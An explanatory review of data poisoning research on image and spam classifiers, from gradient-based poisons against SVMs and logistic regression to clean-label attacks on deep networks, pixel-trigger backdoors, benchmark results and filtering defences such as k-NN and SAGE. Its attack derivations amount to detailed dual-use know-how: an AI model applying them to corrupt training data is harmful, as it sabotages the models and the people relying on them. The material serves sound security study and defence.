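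A very small learner shows the difference. It estimates a single number by averaging its training points. Nine clean points have a mean of 0, which is also the right answer, and the attacker adds a tenth point x between 0 and 10. The average is then

θ*(x) = (9 × 0 + x) / 10 = x/10.

With squared error as the loss, the error-generic attacker maximises (x/10 − 0)². The best choice is the largest value allowed, x = 10, which moves the estimate to 1. An attacker who wants an estimate of exactly 0.5 minimises (x/10 − 0.5)² and places the poison at 5. A poison at 10 would cause a larger error but would move the estimate past 0.5.

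Only the range of allowed values limits the error-generic attacker in this example. If the learner rejected every point above 2, the estimate could move no further than 0.2, and the other attacker could not reach 0.5.

For a real classifier there is no such simple expression for θ*(x), but the attacker can still work out which way to move the poison. By the chain rule, the effect of x on the validation loss is the effect of x on the trained parameters multiplied by the effect of the parameters on the loss. The second factor is an ordinary gradient. To get the first, the attacker uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at its minimum. It must still be zero after x moves a little and the learner retrains, and differentiating this condition gives

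change in θ* per unit change in x = −H⁻¹M.

Here H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and M measures how a change in x alters the training gradient. In the averaging example, the training loss is half the sum of squared distances, so H is 10, M is −1, and the formula correctly gives 1/10. The formula's result is called the implicit gradient because it comes from a condition on θ* rather than a formula for θ*. The attacker moves the poison a short way in the direction that helps the attack, retrains and repeats.

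### One poisoned digit against a support vector machine

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used this approach against the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible on both sides. An SVM gives each training example a weight. Examples beyond the margin on the correct side have weight zero and do not affect the boundary. Examples exactly on the margin have intermediate weights, and those inside it or on the wrong side have the maximum weight, C.

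When the poison moves slightly, the examples on the margin have to stay on it, and the total weights of the two classes have to remain equal. In symbols, with f(x) as the classifier's output, y as the label (+1 or −1) and α as the weight,

y × f(x) = 1 for every example on the margin, and the sum of α × y over all examples = 0.

Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose solution shows how the weights and the boundary change with the poison. Biggio and colleagues used this solution to compute the gradient of the validation loss. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × f(x)), which is zero when the classifier gets an example right and y × f(x) is at least 1.

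The calculation holds only while no example moves from one group to another, so Biggio and colleagues took many tiny steps and updated the SVM after each. The gradient is proportional to the poison's own weight, so the search stops if the poison lands beyond the margin on the correct side, where its weight is zero. They avoided this by starting with a copy of an example from the class under attack and flipping its label, which usually puts it well to the wrong side of the margin. For a linear SVM, the loss can keep growing as the poison moves away from the other data, so they also had to limit how far it could go.

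"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST (7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0), with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs shown in detail, a single poisoned image, equal to 1% of the clean training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started from an image with its label flipped, and optimising the pixels did considerably more harm than the flip alone. The optimised images partly resembled the class whose label they carried. For instance, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

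The damage was this large partly because the experiment was small. Each image has 784 pixels, so the linear classifier had more weights than there were training images, and one image could shift its boundary a long way. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisons and averaged over many random samples, the error rose steadily. It also varied a lot between samples, which they attributed to the small datasets.

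The attacker in these experiments knew all the training data and chose the poison's label. Biggio and colleagues considered it generally unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows all the training data. They called the assumption that the attacker chooses the label an important practical limitation, since a spam filter's users, for example, label the mail. An attacker would also have to turn the computed features back into a real object. This is easy for an image, whose features are its pixels, but much harder for an email or a program.

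### Larger datasets and stronger baselines

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for using very small samples without comparing different attacks, or for generating poisons that could not occur as real inputs. They ran four leading attacks on undefended linear SVMs across several standard datasets, adding poisons equal to 3% of the clean set. On most datasets the four attacks did similar amounts of damage, and the damage varied far more between datasets than between attacks.

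| Dataset | Rise in test error under the best attack |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | less than 4 points |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | less than 4 points |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | about 9 points |
| Enron (spam and ham) | more than 30 points |

Biggio and colleagues also tested the pair of digits 1 and 7, and in their small sample one poisoned image raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points. The attacks and training sets differ, so the two results are compatible, but the later one shows that a result from 100 images can't be applied to a larger dataset.

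Suya and colleagues attributed most of the variation to three properties of the data. A linear classifier resists poisoning better when the classes are far apart, when the examples within each class vary little, and when the set of permitted poisons is small. They proved that these properties matter for simple bell-shaped distributions and derived a bound on the damage for general distributions. A classifier with low error before the attack can still be vulnerable. When they made the Enron task easier by removing the 3% of messages closest to the boundary, the attacks still added more than 30 points to the error.

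The third property also explains how one common defence works. A filter that discards training points far from the rest of their class leaves the attacker fewer possible poisons, like the cut-off at 2 in the averaging example. Cinà and colleagues explain that such filters are based on the reasoning that a poison has to differ from ordinary data to have much effect, and that this difference can make it detectable.

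White-box results are upper bounds on the damage only in a loose sense, though researchers often describe them as upper bounds. An attacker with less information will usually do worse with the same method, but gradient search can stop at a poison that is more damaging than similar ones, and another method may find one that is more damaging still. A successful white-box attack therefore proves that a certain amount of damage is possible on the dataset tested. Because a failed attack does not prove that a dataset is safe, Suya and colleagues turned to theory to find out whether the MNIST pairs were robust.

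### Running the training backwards

The implicit gradient is impractical for neural networks. Storing H takes memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube. A network with 450,000 parameters, small by current standards, has an H with about 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid writing out the whole matrix, but the formula still assumes that training has reached a minimum almost exactly, and practitioners often stop well before that.

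Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the exact minimum with the parameters that the learner reaches after T steps of gradient descent. Each step uses the poison, so the attacker can trace the poison's influence through the steps one at a time, without inverting H.

In the averaging example, the learner starts at θ = 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient of the loss is 10θ − x, so each step halves the current estimate and adds 0.05x. After five steps, θ is about 0.097x, close to the final value of 0.1x. To find how the poison x affects θ, the attacker works backwards from the last step, which contributed 0.05 for each unit of x. Each earlier contribution was halved by every step that followed it, so the other four are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and 0.003125. The sum is about 0.097, so five steps give nearly the same gradient of θ with respect to x as complete training, which gives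 0.1.

In a network, this backward pass needs the parameters from every step, and storing them all takes too much memory. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, point out that if one copy takes a gigabyte and training makes tens of thousands of updates, the full record is unmanageable even on disk. They use gradient descent with momentum, in which each step follows a running average of past gradients, called the velocity. To recover the earlier parameters, they run training in reverse, calculating the previous parameters and velocity from the current ones.

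Running training backwards fails badly with ordinary computer arithmetic. Each training step multiplies the velocity by a number below one, such as 0.9, and rounding removes the last digits of the result. Reversing the step means dividing by 0.9, which over 100 steps enlarges a rounding error almost 38,000-fold. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore save only the digits that rounding would remove, which with a multiplier of 0.9 takes about 200 times less memory than saving everything.

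They wanted to improve models by tuning settings such as the learning rate, and they noted that training data can be treated as one more setting. To demonstrate this, they started with ten blank images, one for each digit, and used gradients to adjust the pixels until a classifier trained on those images performed better on real digits. A poisoner uses the same kind of gradient to make the classifier worse.

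Muñoz-González and colleagues applied the idea, known as back-gradient optimisation, to plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Their published algorithm reverses each step using the gradient at the later parameters, whereas the learner used the gradient at the earlier ones, so the reversal is approximate, though close when the steps are small. The method works for any learner with smooth updates, including neural networks, and its running time grows only in proportion to T.

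### Spam, ransomware and handwritten digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked the overall accuracy of two-class models on two datasets. Spambase has 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other dataset has 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and 549 harmless programs, all described by 400 features of their behaviour. On each dataset, they trained two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline, and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. Each run used 100 clean training examples, 400 validation examples and up to 20 poisons, and they averaged the results over ten random splits.

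On Spambase, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error of both linear classifiers to as much as 30%. The neural network was somewhat more robust, with an error of up to 25%, but on the ransomware data it seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. These were white-box attacks on training sets of 100 examples, so the caution about the SVM results applies here too.

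They then attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with a larger training set. For the error-generic attack, they used 1,000 clean training images, 1,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing, again over ten splits. They made each poison by copying a training image, giving it a random wrong label and optimising its pixels. With 60 poisons, just under 6% of the whole training set, the classifier's error almost doubled. The damage was broadly similar across digits, though 5s were easier to poison than most. As a baseline, they added the same number of validation images with random wrong labels, which did much less damage, so most of the harm came from the optimised pixels and not just the wrong labels.

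In the error-specific attack, the attacker wanted the classifier to mistake 8s for 3s. The training set again had 1,000 clean images, with 4,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The attacker's validation set contained only 8s, all labelled as 3s. Each poison began as a copy of a 3 labelled as an 8, or of an 8 labelled as a 3. With 40 poisons, just under 4% of the poisoned training set, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were mistaken for 3s. The error on 3s increased slightly, and the attack did not noticeably affect other digits.

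The attacker's objective did not include the other digits, even to protect them. They were unharmed because the poisons involved only 3s and 8s and mainly moved the boundary between those two classes. The misread 8s are an error-specific availability violation, like the fifty misread As in the earlier table.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also ran a small test on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. They used only the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 clean training images, ten poisons and five random splits. The attack raised the network's error slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. The network may be harder to poison, or the search may have found weaker poisons for it, but ten poisons, about 1% of the training set, are too few to tell which.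 Muñoz-González and colleagues named the lack of a thorough test on deep networks as their work's main limitation.

The poisons made for logistic regression were visibly distorted, whereas those made for the network looked the same as the original digits. The network's poisons still carried the wrong label, so a person who compared images with labels could have found them.

### Poisons made for one model and used on another

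An attacker who doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm has to compute the poisons on a surrogate model. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this approach on the spam and ransomware data by computing poisons against each of the three models and training the other two on the poisoned data. The attacker still knew the training data and features, so this was far from a black-box setting.

Poisons made for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other. They did less, but still noticeable, damage to the neural network. Poisons made for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. Poisons made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those made for the convolutional network did no more harm to logistic regression than random flips. The second result is weak evidence about transfer, because those poisons had barely affected the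 network they were made for.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an explanation of transfer based on three quantities. The first is how strongly the target model responds to small changes in its input, which makes some targets easier to harm whatever the surrogate. The second is how closely the surrogate's and target's gradients align. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies from one training set to another. A complex surrogate's loss has many small peaks that depend on the particular training set, and the search may stop at one that does not exist in the target. Simpler surrogates have smoother losses and usually produce poisons that transfer better.

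This fits the Spambase results, where the neural network was the hardest target and, as the most complex of the three models, also the poorest surrogate. Demontis and colleagues tested their account on digits, faces and Android malware, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks. Cinà and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, summarise the evidence slightly differently, saying that poisons work better when the surrogate is about as complex as the target.

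Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters to the training loss, which makes the model respond less to small changes in its input. Demontis and colleagues conclude that it may protect against both evasion and poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. The defender can apply it without knowing which examples are poisoned.

### Random label flips and triggers compared

The attacks on digits described so far all required the attacker to optimise the poisons. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tested two attacks that need neither optimisation nor knowledge of the model. It used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The attacks targeted logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

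The first attack gave a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. The second, a simple backdoor, added a white 3 × 3 pixel square to the bottom right corner of the chosen images and labelled them as class 0. The experiment measured how often the model assigned class 0 to test images from other classes when they had the same square. The table gives the results when the attacker altered 20% of the whole training set.

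| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, flipped labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 98.67% |
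| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 73.35% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.45% | 100% |

Flipping labels lowered the accuracy of the linear models by 5 to 7 points, which ordinary testing would reveal. The backdoor usually lowered it by about a point or less, and even with 5% of the images altered it succeeded at least 96.67% of the time. It works so well on MNIST partly because the corner pixels of a handwritten digit are almost always black, so even a linear model can give them large weights without changing its answers on ordinary digits.

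The label flips did much less damage than optimised poisons. When Khan and Abusaqer flipped 5% of the MNIST labels, logistic regression's error rose by about a quarter, from 9.95% to 12.35%. Muñoz-González and colleagues almost doubled the error with a similar share of poisons. The comparison is rough because Khan and Abusaqer used eight times as many training images and altered existing examples instead of adding new ones.

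Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so small differences in their results may be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, the linear SVM lost slightly more accuracy with 10% of the labels flipped than with 20%, which is probably noise. The random forest's resistance to flipped labels is clearer, since it never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy to them on either dataset. It was also the most accurate model before the attacks, but the backdoor succeeded on it every time in five of the six tests and 99.22% of the time in the other.

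## Experiments on deep networks: making one chosen input take one chosen label

An attacker who controls training labels can easily make a network misclassify one particular photograph by adding it to the training set under the wrong label, which the network memorises. Since 2017, researchers have shown that attackers can often get the same result without setting any labels. The attacker slightly alters other training images, which still look correctly labelled, and the trained network then misclassifies the unaltered target photograph. Accuracy on other inputs hardly changes. This clean-label attack is a targeted, error-specific integrity violation.

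How well the attack works depends on how much of the network the victim trains. In an image classifier, all the layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer is a linear classifier applied to those features. Many practitioners take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, keep its features fixed and train only a new last layer. An attacker who has the same pretrained network can then calculate every image's features exactly. Other practitioners fine-tune all the layers, which changes the features during training. Others train from scratch, so the final features don't exist yet when the attacker prepares the poisons.

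### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, set out to trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. Their tool, the influence function, is closely related to the implicit gradient used against small models. It estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image changed slightly:

change in the target's loss ≈ −(1/n) × g · H⁻¹M · (change in the training image).

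Here n is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the parameters, and H and M are defined as in the implicit gradient, with H computed for the average training loss. To use this in an attack, Koh and Liang changed the pixels of a training image in the direction that raises the target's loss, retrained the model, and repeated both steps 100 times. With only two classes, raising the loss on the correct label is enough to make the model predict the other label.

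Koh and Liang tested the attack on photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. The victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using 900 images of each class. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of those 591 separately. They flipped the prediction on 57% of them by altering one of the 1,800 training images, on 77% by altering two, and on all but one by altering ten.

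The pixel changes were invisible, but they moved the altered images in feature space by about the distance between a typical training image and the centre of its class. Koh and Liang noted that a defender might detect the attack by looking at feature space. Ambiguous training images made the most effective poisons. Altering a single photograph, which showed both a dog and a fish, flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 pictures of the same dog.

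The formula is accurate only for small changes to a model that has nearly finished training. The experiment avoided the harder case by training a single linear layer on a small dataset. Koh and Liang expected the attack to be harder with more training examples. By their description, each altered image rounds to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so saving it as an ordinary image file would erase the alteration.

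### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the attacker starts from a base image b that belongs to the poison class, such as a dog, and looks for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target, such as a fish, and f gives an image's features. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the base image, so a person still labels it "dog", and β sets the balance between the two. During training, the classifier has to put the poison on the dog side of its boundary. The target lies at almost the same point in feature space, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

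On the same dogs and fish, with fixed features, adding one poisoned image to the training set made the model misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials. The model's overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this success rate isn't possible in general. Here the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poison.

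The attack failed when all the layers were retrained, because a feature collision exploits a flaw in the features and training on the poison corrects that flaw. The experiment used a small network with a clean accuracy of 74.5% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including planes, frogs and ships. With a single poison, training changed the early layers until the poison lay among the other images of its own class, and the target stayed with its own class.

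To keep the poisons and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target into each base image, at up to 30% opacity, and used many different base images. With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, they got a bird classified as a dog in about 60% of trials. They thought an unsuspecting person would still label such images correctly, but in *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) consider this kind of watermarking easy to detect.

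Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's feature extractor, because a poison that coincides with the target in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's.

### Surrounding the target

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, dealt with unknown extractors by using several surrogate networks and several poisons. Their convex polytope attack places the poisons around the target in each surrogate's feature space. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier's score for the average of several points is the average of its scores for those points. If such a classifier scores five poisons as ships by margins of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2, it scores their average as a ship by a margin of 2, and any other point inside the shape they form by a margin between 1 and 3.

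Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in this method. Once the target is just inside the shape, the objective gives the optimiser no reason to move it further in, and a small difference between the surrogate's features and the victim's can put it outside again. Their attack aims for the centre. It minimises the distance between the target's features and the plain average of the poisons' features,

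‖f(t) − (1/k) × (f(p₁) + … + f(pₖ))‖² / ‖f(t)‖²,

averaged over the surrogates, with a limit on how much any pixel of a poison may change. Fixing the weights at 1/k also removes the slowest part of the calculation. For ten poisons, the attack took seven minutes of computing where convex polytope took 603.

In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the victim kept the features fixed and trained the last layer on 500 images, five of which were poisons. The attacker wanted a particular frog classified as a ship. Across 50 frogs and eight victim networks, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on average, and the convex polytope attack 37.25%. With ten poisons, the rates rose to 57.75% and 51.25%. Raising the limit on pixel changes beyond a modest level made little difference. Failures usually occurred because clean frogs in the training set lay close enough to the target to keep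 it classified as a frog.

These attackers knew which images the victim's feature extractor was trained on. When the surrogates were trained on entirely different images, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

Poisons made for one photograph may not work on another photograph of the same object. To address this, Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the features of five views of a car and placed the poisons around that average. The attack then succeeded on 49.56% of the views they had not used to make the poisons, over 16 percentage points more than with a single view and the same number of poisons.

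### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues attacked networks trained from scratch. If an attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, each training step on it would follow its gradient and make that label more likely. A clean-label attack can't include this mislabelled example, so the attacker instead alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction.

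Write g_t for the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and g_p for the summed gradient of the poisons with their correct labels. A small training step of length η along −g_p changes the target's loss by about −η × (g_t · g_p), so the wrong label becomes more likely whenever the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. The attacker therefore minimises

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ × ‖g_p‖),

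which is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The calculation needs only one trained network and the images to be altered. It doesn't involve the rest of the training set, and it avoids tracing the whole training run backwards.

The weakness is that the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of parameters, while the victim's training passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss on the wrong label falls at every step if the full training gradient stays aligned with g_t and the steps are small enough. They could not guarantee this alignment, but when they measured it during training, it stayed positive on average for a poisoned network and became negative for a clean one. Even under the theorem's conditions, training could stop at a point where the right label is still more likely.

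Practitioners often shift, crop and flip images at random during training. When the victim did this and the attacker did not account for it, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the poisons.

For CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random pairs of target and poison class, and trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset. They altered 1% of the training images by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, gave the target the attacker's label 90% of the time. In the same tests, the feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time and the bullseye objective 3.75%. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time when 0.05% of the images were altered by up to 8 levels, but this figure comes from only ten target images with one trained network each.

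They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they could not inspect. They allowed changes of up to 32 levels and trained the service's model five times. The attacker's label ranked first in one run and in the top five in every run.

### The same attacks under common conditions

Each of these experiments used its own networks, datasets and limits, so the success rates don't show which attack is strongest. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced a common benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). The benchmark limits every pixel change to 8 levels, gives the attacker the parameters of only one model, and runs each attack on 100 randomly assigned cases. In the CIFAR-10 tests, poisons make up 1% of the training images. Aghakhani and colleagues reported the results and added a test on a network with the same architecture but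 different weights.

| Attack | Fixed features, attacker has the exact network (CIFAR-10) | Fixed features, same architecture but different weights (CIFAR-10) | From scratch (CIFAR-10) | From scratch (TinyImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 1.33% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 10% | 2.33% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

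Feature collision's success rate fell from 100% in its original test to 22%, even when the attacker knew the feature extractor exactly. Bullseye polytope's fell from 85% to 10% when only the weights of the victim's network changed, so with one surrogate these attacks depend on very precise knowledge of that network. Bullseye polytope's 44% success rate on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small training images in 200 classes, is surprising because Aghakhani and colleagues did not design the attack for training from scratch.

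Gradient matching's 26% is an average over three kinds of network. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark themselves and got 29.67%, averaging 45% on the ResNet-18 they had used to compute the poisons, 36% on a similar network and 8% on an older design called VGG11. With six surrogates, two of each kind, the average rose to 40.67%. Most of the drop from 90% therefore comes from the stricter pixel limit and the attacker's ignorance of the victim's architecture.

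Success rates on the benchmark vary between studies. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, followed its protocol with 20 trials per setting and found that gradient matching succeeded 75% of the time on ResNet-18 at the 8-level limit, while Geiping and colleagues reported 45%. With 20 trials, chance alone can move such a rate by nearly 20 points in either direction, and the two groups may have trained their networks differently.

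### How much success varies between targets

Early experiments suggested that some images are easier to attack than others. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded 70% of the time against planes that the clean network classified with little confidence, compared with 53% for random planes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied this variation systematically. They used gradient matching to attack the first 100 test images of planes in CIFAR-10, trying to make the network assign each image to each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. For each attack they trained eight networks, with poisons making up 1% of the whole training set.

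The mean success rate was 78.94%. Of the attacks, 58.67% succeeded on all eight networks and 17.44% succeeded on three at most. The attacks that failed on at least one network worked on about half the networks on average.

To predict which images are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues measured how steadily a clean model classifies them. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct predictions for one image over all the epochs of many clean training runs:

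EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N),

where M is the number of runs, each from different random starting weights, and N is the number of epochs in each. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. One car had an EPA of 0.9988, so the models got it right 3,995 times, and attacks on it succeeded 22.22% of the time. Another had an EPA of 0.6775, and attacks on that one succeeded 90.28% of the time.

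They then compared the 50 steadiest and the 50 least steady images in every class, which required training 72,000 networks, which they call attack instances. Gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the steadiest plane images and 93.83% of the time on the least steady.

Part of this gap could be an artefact, because a clean model often misclassifies the least steady images anyway, sometimes with the label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such cases among 9,000 pairs of image and poison class. They removed these cases when comparing poison classes, but they don't mention removing them when comparing steady and unsteady images.

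Two of their other tests suggest that the effect is still real. In the first, with fixed features, they used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the steadiest of these images and 94.7% of the least steady, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%. In the second, they trained models from scratch and tried to make them classify planes as birds. They restricted the less steady group to images that the finished clean model classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. The attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time on that group, compared with 46.8% on the steadiest images, so the model's confidence at the end of training would not have revealed the difference.

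EPA is much less useful for ranking ordinary images. Among 200 random planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation for bullseye polytope was stronger, at −0.511. The dominant prediction score, a version of EPA that needs no true labels, measures how often the models make their most common prediction. Its correlations were −0.095 for gradient matching and −0.390 for bullseye polytope.

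### Poison classes, budgets and a failed prediction

Attack success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants, called the poison class. In tests by Xu and colleagues, average success for birds ranged from 60% for the hardest poison class to 84% for the easiest, and for ships from 67% to 93%. EPA can't predict these differences because it doesn't depend on the poison class, so Xu and colleagues added two measures that do.

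Poisoning distance is the length of the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model give the target the wrong label. The other measure is the minimum budget that Lu and colleagues' reachability bound requires for the parameters after that step. Each measure correctly ordered the hardest and easiest poison classes for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Neither is a safe limit for one image, because the attacker may get the same wrong label with different parameters.

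Smaller budgets made the difference between images clearer. The table shows how well gradient matching worked on dogs, which are easy to attack at the usual budget of 1%.

| Share of the whole training set poisoned | Steadiest dogs | Least steady dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Larger budgets didn't remove the difference. In a test on ten of the steadiest CIFAR-10 images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%.

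The measure failed on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues attacked images from one class with a budget of 0.05%, aiming at two poison classes. Gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% and 78.1% of attempts against the steadiest images but only 25.0% and 53.1% against the least steady, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Bullseye polytope showed no consistent pattern. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to underfitting, though they did not test this explanation. They argue that, with only 500 training images per class, the clean models' predictions fluctuate too much to be informative.

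### What an average success rate hides

A mean of 79% could arise because every image has a 79% chance of being misclassified each time the victim trains a network, or because 79% of images are always misclassified and the rest never are. The results for planes fall between these cases but closer to the second, so retraining with a new random seed would protect few of the easy targets.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report success on the hardest images, because security is about the worst case. That is the right test of an attack's power, but a defender's worst case is the easiest image, because an attacker who can choose among many targets will pick that one. Average success measures neither. Someone who wants any one of a hundred malicious files to pass a scanner needs only one easy target, whereas someone who wants a camera to misidentify a particular person has to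 work with that person's photograph, however difficult it is.

The choice of class pair can distort an average in the same way. Aghakhani and colleagues followed earlier work in trying to make models classify frogs as ships, and one version of their attack succeeded 47.25% of the time. Over all 90 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, the same version's success rate was 40.83%.

### Filtering by neighbours

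Defences that test whether a training example lowers overall accuracy, such as Reject On Negative Impact, are of little use here because these poisons barely affect overall accuracy. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that instead finds each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. If an attacker wants a plane classified as a frog, the poisons are pictures of frogs whose features surround those of the plane, so most of their neighbours are planes.

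Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on their 500-image training sets. With five poisons and k set to 10, the filter removed almost every poison and cut the success rate of bullseye polytope from 42.5% to zero. It discarded about 26 images, roughly four in five of them clean. With ten poisons and the same k, the attack still succeeded 26.5% of the time, and the defender had to raise k to 22 to stop it.

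An attacker can overwhelm the filter by adding more poisons than there are clean images in the target's class, because the poisons' neighbours are then mostly other poisons. The filter is also weaker if the target belongs to none of the classes. When Aghakhani and colleagues used pictures of flowers as targets, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time with k set to 50. Discarding the images farthest from the centre of their class worked even less well against many poisons. With 25 poisons, removing 40% of the training set lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

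Gradient matching doesn't need to move poisons close to the target, so they are harder to filter out. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class, then removed the 500 images in that class that looked most unusual in feature space. This removed 248 poisons, while removing 500 images at random would have caught about 200.

They had more success with differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that no single example has much effect. But lowering the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. The voting defence described earlier also applies here, but it again leaves each model short of training data.

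### Starting from two confirmed poisons

SAGE, the defence that Han and colleagues developed, assumes that the defender has already identified a few poisons. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the defender has 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns every image into features. SAGE then estimates the probability that a training image is a poison by comparing it with the verified ones:

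probability = (total weight of the verified poisons) / (total weight of all verified images).

The weight of a verified image is e^(s × similarity), where similarity is the cosine of the angle between its features and those of the tested image, and s is a scale learned in advance. SAGE discards the tested image if the probability that it is poisoned is at least one half. Suppose s is 13 and the tested image has a similarity of 0.7 to all 20 verified clean images. If its similarity to both verified poisons is 0.9, the probability is 57% and SAGE discards it. If that similarity is 0.85, the probability is 41% and SAGE keeps it.

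Han and colleagues tested the defence SAGE against the feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching attacks. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every setting, and no attack then succeeded more than 5% of the time. It removed 1.5–2.0% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. EPIC, a defence that drops images with isolated gradients, limited gradient matching to a 5–10% success rate but discarded about 40% of the training set. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poisons but reduced the success rate of bullseye polytope from 30% to 10%.

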